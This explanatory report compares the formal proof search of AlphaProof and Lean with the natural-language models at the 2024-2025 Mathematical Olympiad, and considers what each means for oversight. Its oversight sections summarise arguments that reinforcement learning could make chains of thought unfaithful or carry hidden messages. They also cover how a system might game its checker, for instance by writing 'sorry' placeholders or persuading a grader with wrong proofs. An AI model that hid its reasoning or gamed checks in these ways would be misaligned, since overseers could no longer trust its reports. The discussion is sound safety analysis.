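# Formal search and general language models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2025: what the results show about overseeing AI

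## What is the Olympiad, and how do the two kinds of system work in outline?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Seven countries took part in the first, held in Romania in 1959, and more than 100 now send teams of up to six. AI developers now use its problems to test mathematical reasoning. In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the first gold-medal scores by AI. By July 2026 a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote had scored the full 42, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve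 flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

The 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, searched for proofs in formal languages that a computer can check. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, as a student would.

### The contest

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* forbid books, calculators, computers and communication devices. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory (the properties of whole numbers) and combinatorics (counting and arrangement).

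Every Olympiad problem requires a proof, an argument that covers every possible case. For example, to prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair, whereas checking examples such as 3 + 5 and 7 + 11 would always leave infinitely many pairs unchecked. Olympiad proofs are much harder to find and can run to several pages.

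Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?* explains that full marks require a complete and correct argument, but partial progress can earn partial credit. The team's leaders and a group of coordinators from the host organisation assess each script independently, using a marking scheme that the Jury (the assembled team leaders) has approved beforehand, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to higher levels and, as a last resort, to the Jury. The two AI scores, 28 and 35 points, came from four and five perfect solutions respectively, with no partial credit.

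The Jury settles the medals after the marking. According to *IMO medal boundaries*, the practice is to rank contestants by total score and give medals to about half of them, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The score needed for gold therefore depends on how hard that year's contestants found the problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* show how far it can move:

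| Year | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | Gold medallists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 52 of 619 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 of 609 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 of 630 |

"Silver in 2024, gold in 2025" describes the results accurately but measures progress only roughly, because the medal boundaries change each year. A score of 28 would have won gold in 2021 but only just silver in 2025. The 2025 models scored 35, exactly the gold boundary that year.

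### Language models and how developers train them

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its basic training task is next-token prediction, in which it assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. After "The sum of two odd numbers is", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "even". To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

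The model is a neural network, made of many simple numerical units connected in layers. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network predicts. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more likely next time. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts.

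A model trained only to predict text can write a sentence that sounds like the next line of a proof but is false. Developers therefore add a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to calculate 17 × 24, for example, the model might write a hundred answers. A short program compares each answer with 408, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones.

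The success signal is whatever decides that an attempt counts as a success. In the multiplication example, it is an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is people's preferences between outputs. Proofs are harder to check against an answer key, because correct proofs of the same theorem can look quite different and a program cannot simply compare them with a stored solution. The two kinds of Olympiad system differ largely in what they use instead.

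Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered straight away said "sugar cube" and then justified it. A model that used a chain of thought went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

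Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on a problem after training, whether on a longer chain of thought or on more attempts. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, twenty independent tries will include at least one correct solution about 88 per cent of the time. The extra tries help only if a person or program can identify a correct one, which is easy with an answer key but hard when the tries are all plausible proofs.

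### Search, with a policy and a value function

Search means trying a step, seeing where it leads, and going back to try another if the result looks poor. In chess, the standard example, each position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means considering about 810,000 lines of play. No program can follow every line very far ahead.

Two learned components keep the search manageable. The policy proposes next steps, such as a handful of chess moves worth considering. The value function estimates how promising a position is, so that the program can drop a line that leaves it a queen down and search others instead. Google DeepMind combined both with reinforcement learning in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, and AlphaProof applies the same approach to proofs.

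A proof can be treated as a game of this sort. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is a step of reasoning, and the player wins when nothing remains. Something has to enforce the rules, as a chess program does by refusing illegal moves, and AlphaProof uses Lean for this.

### Lean, tactics and the kernel

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. People use proof assistants to write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. According to the Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a computer can help with a theorem by finding a proof or by verifying an existing one. Finding can be much harder than verifying. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a moment.

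A formal statement is a mathematical claim in a language such as Lean. Here is a very simple one:

```
theorem and_commutative (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P
```

The word after `theorem` is just a name. The part in brackets declares that P and Q are propositions, meaning claims such as "it is raining" and "it is cold". The sign ∧ stands for "and", and the arrow stands for "implies". The whole line means that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. Lean requires a proof even for a statement this obvious.

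The usual way to supply it is with tactics. A tactic is a command that changes what remains to be proved, which Lean displays as a list of goals together with the assumptions available. Four tactics are enough here:

| Tactic | What it does | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | assumes "P and Q" and names that assumption h | Q ∧ P |
| `apply And.intro` | splits an "and" into its two parts | Q, and separately P |
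| `exact h.right` | proves Q with the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.left` | proves P with the first half of h | none |

If someone tries `exact h.left` at the third step, Lean returns an error, because the first half of h proves P and the current goal is Q. Some tactics are far more powerful than these and carry out a long stretch of algebra in one command.

Tactics are programs and can have bugs, so Lean makes them assemble a complete record of the argument, called the proof term. For the example above, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the term as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`. This function takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel, Lean's small trusted core, then checks that the term proves the statement.

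The kernel only checks proof terms, so a faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, according to the Lean language reference. At worst, the tactic builds a term that the kernel rejects. Lean can also export proof terms for a separate program to check, as *What is the kernel?* describes, so a sceptic need not rely on Lean's own software.

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If someone had mistyped the theorem as P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, the kernel would have accepted a proof of that statement, and nothing in Lean would have revealed the mistake. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalization.

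### The two kinds of system

A formal search system puts these parts together. It starts from a version of the problem in a formal language, which in 2024 human experts wrote by hand. In AlphaProof's case the policy reads the current goals, which Lean prints as text, and proposes several tactics. Lean runs them and returns either an error or a new list of goals. The value function estimates how much of the proof is still to come, and the search concentrates on the branches that look closest to finished. When a branch has no goals left, the kernel checks the result. (AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry problem, paired a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry instead of using Lean.)

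A natural-language system reads the problem as the organisers wrote it, works through a chain of thought and writes a proof in prose. It uses no proof checker. OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, describes a model working in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's 2025 entry, a version of its Gemini model, also worked within the contest's time limit.

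The two kinds of system overlap too much to be described as search on one side and next-token prediction on the other. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof's network by next-token prediction on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text before using reinforcement learning. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Gemini model had extra reinforcement learning and could explore several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Both systems learned from their own attempts and used a good deal of computation on each problem. The clearer difference is that AlphaProof had Lean to determine whether a proof was correct, while a model writing in prose has no equally dependable check.

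### What oversight means

Overseeing an AI system means checking whether its output is right and whether it reached that output in an acceptable way. At the Olympiad, different people make these two checks on the human contestants. Coordinators read the scripts to decide whether the proofs are correct. Invigilators watch the room, and their chief reports to the Jury on how the examination went. A student who copies a correct proof from a hidden phone still risks disqualification.

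For Google DeepMind's 2025 entry, the organisers did only the coordinators' half of this work. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed that the submitted answers were complete and correct, but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organisation could not validate how much computation the AI models had used, whether any human had been involved, or whether the results were reproducible.

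An observer with full access to the developer's records could probably settle those facts about the circumstances of an attempt. How the system arrived at its argument is harder to establish. A language model's chain of thought gives some indication, because it shows intermediate steps in readable words. But the model produces that text in the same way as any other text, so it may omit or misdescribe what led to the answer. Researchers can also study the model's inner workings, but the interpretability of current models, meaning how well people can understand those workings, remains poor. A formal search system records a tree of the tactics it tried, with a number attached to each position. The tree shows where the search went, but not why the network preferred one tactic to another.

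The better people can check an answer, the less they need to know about how the system found it. If there is a reliable way to check every proof, a mathematician can use the proofs without knowing how the system produced them. But when a proof is too long for anyone to read closely, or a task has no agreed marking scheme, knowing how the system reached its output is part of the evidence that the output is right.

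## Why are search systems and language models thought to need different oversight?

Some AI safety writers think systems that combine search with learning pose different oversight problems from models that only predict the next token. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*, for example, argues that a future brain-like AI would have a safety profile more like that of MuZero, a game-playing successor to AlphaZero, than that of a language model.

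People who distinguish search systems from language models disagree about which are easier to oversee. Some prefer models that stay close to human text, because people can read their reasoning and the models seem to share human concepts. Developers of formal search systems prefer search, because a computer can check its output.

### The argument for staying close to human text

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) argues that this kind of training makes language models less safe.

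Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues that firm guarantees are possible only for systems with precise definitions, and that nobody has precisely defined what people value. That would require defining nearly every concept people use. Language models seem to avoid this problem because they learn everyday concepts from text without anyone defining them. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, does not suggest turning the solar system into paperclips when a user asks for a plan to make them, and it does not count the extinction of all life as a cure for cancer.

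The next premise is that these concepts are only rough copies of human ones. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. Demski infers that a model's concepts work well enough in ordinary use but would fail under heavy optimisation. A training process that rewarded whatever best fitted a model's own idea of a helpful answer would tend to find the cases where that idea differs from a person's. Developers would then have to specify exactly what they wanted, a task that language models had seemed to let them avoid.

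Demski makes a parallel argument about readable reasoning. When GPT-4 works through a problem step by step, the text is, in a weak sense, how it reaches the answer. The network does relatively little computation for each token, and nobody has trained it to prompt itself in clever ways. It processes its own text much as it would process a person's. The training of o1, by contrast, rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers, which includes better reasoning but could include other patterns too. If writing "wait, let me check" made the network's answers more accurate, training would reinforce the phrase whether or not any checking followed. In principle, a model could develop a private language in this way.

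One commenter objected that helpful answers are little evidence of a model's real goals. Demski replied that the difference between a model's answers and its goals hardly matters at GPT-4's level of ability, because GPT-4 does not seem to pursue any goal coherently enough to hide it. This is no reassurance about models much more capable than GPT-4.

Nadav Brandes's *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) puts more weight on what training rewards. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and RL for reinforcement learning.) The post argues that models trained purely on human text are relatively safe for three reasons:

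- They learn to imitate people, so there is only weak pressure on them to exceed human ability.
- Software can combine many of their predictions into longer reasoning, and people can read every step.
- Nothing trains them to plan ahead, so they have no reason to deceive strategically or to act as agents.

Brandes's earlier post, *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023), illustrates the first reason with games. A program that learns chess by predicting human moves will end up weaker than one like AlphaZero, which learned by trying to win and isn't limited by human skill.

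According to Brandes, reinforcement learning on hard problems undermines all three reasons. It rewards planning, and it rewards solving the problem whether or not a person could have solved it. Because only the final result counts, the written steps need not represent the model's reasoning. Even if developers require the steps to look logical, the model might use them to carry extra information that a reader would miss.

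Brandes accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which mostly encourages a model to use abilities it already has. A commenter asked why this method would not also teach a model to plan or deceive. Brandes answered that writing a passage a user will like takes little planning, while solving a complex problem takes a lot. This account of the incentives is plausible, but the post does not measure how any model responds to them.

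The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini make a related case for language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. They consider it a safety advantage that such an agent stores its goals in text people can read.

### A ranking of designs

In the discussion under Demski's post, one commenter suggested that models like o1 might be safer than the alternative. Another answered that this depends on what the alternative is, and ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

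| Rank | Design | Where the reasoning takes place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pre-trained model with a little training on human feedback, which other software calls many times | Largely in ordinary text that passes between the calls |
| 2 | A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful | Largely in text that people can still read |
| 3 | The same kind of model without those measures | In text that may turn into a private shorthand |
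| 4 | A model that carries its reasoning forward as numbers instead of words | Inside the network |

The ranking came with a prediction that the less safe designs would be more capable, so companies would move steadily down the list. The hope was to stay at the second design for as long as possible. Faithful reasoning (text that reflects how the model actually reached its answer) lets people notice when training has given a model bad goals, though it does not give the model good ones.

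One proposed measure is a paraphraser, a separate model that rewords the chain of thought as it is produced. Rewording should destroy any message hidden in the exact wording while keeping the plain meaning. According to another comment, the paraphraser would need to vary its wording widely and resist manipulation by the text it was rewording. Rewarding reasoning that looks clear would not be enough, because clear prose can contain a hidden pattern.

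The 2025 Olympiad models belong at the second or third rank, depending on what their developers did to keep the reasoning faithful. AlphaProof is harder to place. Like the first design, it consists of a pre-trained model that other software calls many times, but reinforcement learning heavily shaped that model, and it writes Lean code.

### The reply: reasoning in text is better than reasoning out of sight

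Several people in both discussions thought that models like o1 might help. A commenter on Brandes's post argued that a chain of thought makes the same underlying model more capable, so that "less of the computation is done inside the black box".

The commenter later described a thought experiment with a large model and a small one. Both have to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 5, so that 6 + 2 gives 3. The large model learns to produce the answer immediately. The small one cannot, but it becomes equally good at the task once training rewards it for writing out the steps. It probably relies on those steps, since it failed without them. People could test this by inserting a plausible mistake into the steps and seeing whether the answer changed. They could not run this test on the large model, because it writes no steps.

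Another commenter doubted that the reasoning takes place in the text. On this view, the written steps are only a projection of what happens inside the network, which remains opaque. The commenter recalled an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to behave badly wrote spurious justifications and then did the bad thing anyway. The first commenter agreed that written reasoning is not automatically faithful, but thought making it faithful would be easier than interpreting a very large network directly.

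Much of the disagreement was about which systems to compare. The defender of reasoning models conceded that reinforcement learning probably adds risk to a given underlying model, but was comparing two systems of equal ability, one that reasons in text and one that reasons internally. Brandes rejected that comparison, arguing that the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of ability. Which comparison is relevant depends on the decision being made. A mathematician choosing between two systems that can both solve a problem has reason to prefer the one with readable steps, but a developer deciding whether to train a model further has to consider the ability that the training would add.

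### The argument for checked output

The developers of formal search systems are more concerned with errors in fluent text. Google DeepMind noted when it announced AlphaProof that natural-language systems can produce plausible but incorrect steps, even though they learn from far more data than formal systems do. A familiar false proof shows how easily this can happen:

1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
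2. Multiply both sides by a, which gives a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides, which gives a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise to get (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
5. Cancel (a − b), which leaves a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and so 2 = 1.

The fifth line divides by zero, although every line looks like ordinary algebra. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero. Here the factor, a − b, is zero, so no such proof exists and Lean rejects that line.

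Hubert and colleagues argue from this difference that formal systems provide the foundation for AI agents whose "reasoning process and outputs can be trusted", even beyond existing human proofs. In their account, researchers check a language model's mathematics by comparing its final answer with a known one, or by using another fallible system to compare its steps with a reference proof. Neither method guarantees that the mathematics is correct, and neither helps much with an unsolved problem. Lean can check a proof without a reference proof.

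Harmonic, a company that develops a formal system called Aristotle, makes the practical case. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* describes a "verification problem": as AI produces more text and code, its users spend more of their time checking it. Software engineers, for instance, write less code and review more. Harmonic says that its Olympiad proofs needed no human checking, because Lean had verified them. (Aristotle's geometry solver works outside Lean, though its solutions also have to pass a machine check.)

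The argument is strong for a proof's correctness if the formal statement matches the original problem. It is weaker for the "reasoning process", because a valid proof does not show why the network chose its steps. Demski and Brandes want to know whether a capable system might do something its developers never intended, and a valid proof provides little evidence about that.

### Four questions behind the distinction

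"Search versus next-token prediction" combines four questions, and a system can resemble AlphaProof on one and a plain language model on another:

| Question | Model trained only to predict text | 2025 Gemini model | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides success? | The next token in the training text | Next-token prediction, then a score for its attempts | Next-token prediction, then proofs checked by Lean |
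| What can the optimisation exploit? | Regularities in human text, including common errors | Mistakes in the scoring | Mainly loopholes in the set-up and faulty formal statements |
| Can people read the steps? | Yes, if it reasons in text | Yes, but the text may not reflect the reasoning | Yes, if they know Lean |
| How far has it moved from human examples? | Very little | Further, through reinforcement learning | Further still, through its own proofs |

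None of these writers set out predictions for both Olympiad systems, but their arguments imply some.

AlphaProof succeeds only when Lean verifies a complete proof. Hubert and colleagues also subtracted one point for every tactic it used, to encourage short proofs. Luong and Lockhart report that Gemini's additional training used theorem-proving data, but do not say what scored its attempts. On Demski and Brandes's view, what matters is that both systems learned from outcomes, so both should carry the risks of optimisation. Hubert and colleagues, like Harmonic, would expect a large difference between the two systems, because Lean's check is far more dependable than a judgement about prose.

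Optimisation can exploit any gap between the success signal and what people want. Lean has such a gap built in, because the keyword `sorry` can stand in for a missing piece of proof while people work on the rest. A system rewarded only for avoiding errors could write `sorry` everywhere. AlphaProof's training environment therefore rejects tactics that use it, and the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the finished proof contains no such placeholders. If the case for formal checking is right, AlphaProof cannot earn a success with an invalid proof when precautions like these are in place. A natural-language system, however, could learn to write wrong proofs that persuade its grader. Demski would add that it might learn wording that raises its score for reasons no reader can see.

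The potential harm depends on what the system deals with. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years without trying to gain power over people, because everything useful for winning is within the game. Another participant replied that language models deal with far more of the real world, so similar skill in them would be more worrying. Lean is closer to chess in this respect. Brandes considers reinforcement learning on mathematics less dangerous than training a system to get things done in the world, but more dangerous than plain language modelling.

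**Can people read the steps?** Demski's argument implies that Gemini's chain of thought should become a less reliable guide as reinforcement learning continues, even if its finished proofs remain clear. The Olympiad's graders found most of those proofs easy to follow, but that is no evidence about the chain of thought. AlphaProof's tactics cannot drift in meaning, because Lean gives each one a fixed effect. One commenter expected that even a language invented by an AI for mathematics would stay fairly intelligible if automatic checking constrained it. Another was less hopeful, citing Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory, the basis of a disputed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. The theory is very hard to understand even though it uses something like ordinary mathematical English.

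Aristotle combines Lean code with ordinary language. According to the Harmonic Team, its model writes a hidden chain of thought before each step in Lean and adds informal comments to the code, which keep its earlier reasoning available later in the proof. The developers had to enforce the comments early in training, but later reinforcement learning was enough to make them appear throughout. So rewarding results does not always eliminate ordinary language, at least where it helps the search. It is harder to tell whether the model uses the comments in the sense a reader would take from them.

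AlphaProof probably moved further from human examples than Gemini did. It first copied tactics from human-written proofs, then learned from proofs it had found itself. Hubert and colleagues say this took it "far beyond imitating existing proofs". Luong and Lockhart gave Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on Olympiad problems. A commenter on Demski's post thought it would be hard for reasoning models to move away from human language, because they rely on it to choose their next move. The commenter named mathematical proof as a possible exception, since it might eventually supply enough training data for a model to diverge.

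Brandes treats this distance as a drawback, and the argument implies that AlphaProof should be the less human-like and less predictable of the two. Hubert and colleagues see it as the main reason to want a formal checker, because once a system goes beyond what people have proved, there may be no human solution to compare its work with.

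## How did AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve four problems in 2024?

AlphaProof took on five of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad and solved three. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, because Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib, lacked many of the notions that Olympiad geometry needs. The problems go by the labels P1 to P6:

| Problem | Subject | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
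| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| P3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved in 19 seconds |
| P5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |

### Lean as the environment

In reinforcement learning, an environment is whatever a system acts on and gets feedback from. AlphaProof's environment is Lean. AlphaProof proposes tactics and gets feedback from Lean on each one. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

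Every tactic earns a reward of −1. The return from a position is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a shorter proof gives a higher return. For example, a position that needs four more tactics has a return of −4.

The rule changes when a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two subgoals, and compare two ways of doing it:

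| Split | Longest-branch return | Return if all tactics counted |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of 3 and 7 tactics | −(1 + 7) = −8 | −(1 + 3 + 7) = −11 |
| Branches of 5 and 5 tactics | −(1 + 5) = −6 | −(1 + 5 + 5) = −11 |

The longest-branch rule favours the balanced split, whereas adding up all the tactics would rate the two equally. The balanced split is also easier to search. With six possible tactics at every step, it has 2 × 6⁵ = 15,552 sequences to consider, compared with 6⁷ + 6³ = 280,152 for the other.

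The reward depends on the number of tactics, not on how much each one does, which encourages very dense proofs. For a 2020 Olympiad problem, an inequality in four variables, Hubert and colleagues give a proof with only two tactics. The first applies a known inequality between weighted averages, and the second uses `nlinarith`, a powerful tactic for inequalities, to prove the rest.

The environment lets the search work on one subgoal at a time by temporarily closing the others with a stand-in axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A finished proof that still relied on a stand-in would be invalid, so every completed proof is run separately through the standard Lean program and checked to confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

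### The network and the tree search

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its encoder turns the text of the current goals into a list of numbers, which both the policy and the value function use. The policy generates six candidate tactics, and the value function estimates the return, which amounts to predicting how many tactics the longest remaining branch will need.

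The search builds a tree in which each node is a position in the proof and each link is a tactic. It repeats a cycle of three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the original statement, it follows the highest-scoring tactic at each node until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded.
2. **Expansion.** The policy proposes six tactics there and Lean runs them. The search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position.
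3. **Updating.** The value function's estimate for the new position goes back up the path, adjusting the averages and visit counts along the way.

The score in the first stage comes from a formula called PUCT, which AlphaProof adapts from AlphaZero. For a position s and a tactic a, it is:

```
score = Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(total visits from s) / (N(s,a) + 1)
```

The first term favours tactics that look good so far. The rest is a bonus for tactics that the search has neglected.

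| Term | Meaning | In AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) | How close the tactic seems to bring the proof to its end | 0.99 to the power (steps left − 1), so a tactic that finishes the goal scores 1 |
| π(a\|s) | How likely the policy is to propose the tactic | Softened by the exponent 1/τ, with τ = 200 |
| N(s,a) | How often the search has tried the tactic | Starts at 0, and the bonus shrinks as it grows |
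| c(s) | How much weight the bonus gets | About 0.001 at first, rising to about 0.7 after 3,200 visits |

In an invented example, the search has visited a position 100 times, choosing tactic A 95 times and tactic B 5 times. A seems to leave 8 steps and B 12, so their Q values are 0.932 and 0.895. If the policy term is 0.5 for both, the bonuses are 0.002 and 0.027, and A still has the higher score, 0.934 to 0.922. If the search went on choosing A until the position had 200 visits, B's score would reach 0.968 while A's stayed at 0.934. The search would therefore switch to B before then, which guards against the first five tries having been misleading.

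With τ = 200, the policy has almost no effect on this formula. A tactic that is fifty times as likely as another under the policy gets a bonus only about 2 per cent larger. The policy matters mainly at the expansion stage, because the search can only choose among tactics that the policy has generated. Six tactics may not be enough at an important position, so the policy generates six more after roughly 2,150 visits.

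Normally AlphaProof needs only one good tactic at a position, but when a position has several subgoals, it has to prove all of them. Hubert and colleagues call these positions AND nodes and replace Q with 1 − Q there, so that the search favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If one subgoal is impossible, the whole branch fails, and any effort spent proving the easier ones first is wasted. The search passes the hardest subgoal's value back up the tree, in line with the longest-branch rule.

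A proof has no opponent, so AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

The value function only steers this search. AlphaProof wastes time if the function rates a hopeless position too highly, and may miss a proof if it rates a good position too low. Neither error can make a false proof count as a success, because the Lean kernel checks the proof. AlphaProof also learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, so training doesn't reward the network for producing positions that its value function overrates.

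### Training

The first stage of training, next-token prediction, went through its 300 billion tokens of text roughly 50 times. It gave the network a general grasp of mathematical and programming language. In the second stage the network learned from about 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics taken from human-written proofs in Mathlib. This taught the policy to write Lean tactics and gave the value function its first estimates of how long proofs take. It was cheap, at about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's specialised AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

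Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had written in Lean. A chess program can generate endless games from one starting position, but a program that proves theorems needs many different theorems to practice on. The developers therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and added the model's own translations when a small version of AlphaProof could prove them equivalent to an expert's. The finished translator produced some 80 million Lean versions of about 1 million problems. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

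Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem can still be a useful exercise. For instance, if the translator drops the condition that a number is positive, the resulting statement may be false, and AlphaProof can practise disproving it by proving the opposite. AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in about half of its attempts.

A program called the matchmaker chose the problems AlphaProof practised on. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. It rarely returned to problems that AlphaProof could reliably prove, and never to those AlphaProof had disproved. Each attempt began with a budget of 250 search cycles, which rose by 17 per cent for every recent failure, up to 16,000. When an attempt succeeded, the policy learned to predict the tactics in the proof, and the value function learned to predict the number of steps remaining.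 The network did not learn directly from failed attempts. One in ten training examples still came from Mathlib.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equal to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search cycles per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search, because training had not yet made the network as good at guiding it.

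### Test-time reinforcement learning

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on the problem itself. Gemini first writes variants of the problem in Lean, using 791 example pairs as a guide. A variant might be a special case, a generalisation, a possible intermediate step or an analogous problem. If the task is to find every function f with some property, one variant might add the assumption that f(0) = 0, and another might require only a proof that f never takes the same value twice. Other software makes small systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants are used to generate more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants for a single problem.

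AlphaProof then runs its usual reinforcement learning on the original problem and its variants together. At first it may fail every attempt at the original and so learn nothing from them. But it can prove some of the easier variants, and Lean verifies those proofs. Learning from these proofs may enable it to prove harder variants and eventually the original. Training on that problem stops once AlphaProof has proved it.

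Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on formal-imo, a collection of 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, that experts had translated into Lean:

| Method and average computation per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
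| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The rise from 43.7 to 58.3 per cent is substantial, but it took a thousand times as much computation. The table does not show how well ordinary search would have done with 500 TPU-days, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the method. Combinatorics improved least at every stage.

Old problems are also an imperfect test. The developers kept Lean proofs of the benchmark problems out of the training data, but the text used in the first stage of training might have included ordinary-language solutions to some of them. The 2024 contest avoided this because its problems were new.

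Test-time training also complicates oversight. It changes the network's weights as the network works on a hard problem, so earlier tests of its behaviour may no longer apply by the time it finds a proof. The kernel's check of that proof doesn't depend on the weights and remains just as reliable.

### The contest

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. It had also arranged for two independent mathematicians to judge any solutions by the official rules. They were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems.

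Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had told the developers that they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. P5 was so awkward to formalize that the experts failed to do so on the first day.

Four of the five problems require an answer as well as a proof. In P1, for example, the task is to find every real number α such that the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n. (The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.) Gemini, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers for each of the four problems. AlphaProof then tried to disprove each candidate for up to ten minutes.

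The correct answer to P1 is the even whole numbers. A guess of "all whole numbers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. If α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n, and other even numbers work the same way. Proving that nothing else works is harder.

AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong guesses for P1 and 98 per cent for P2, but only 7 per cent for P6, probably because disproving a guess for P6 can mean solving a large part of the problem. The task is to find the smallest number c such that, for every function f in a given class, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. To disprove a guess of 5, AlphaProof would have to show that there are never more than 4 values.

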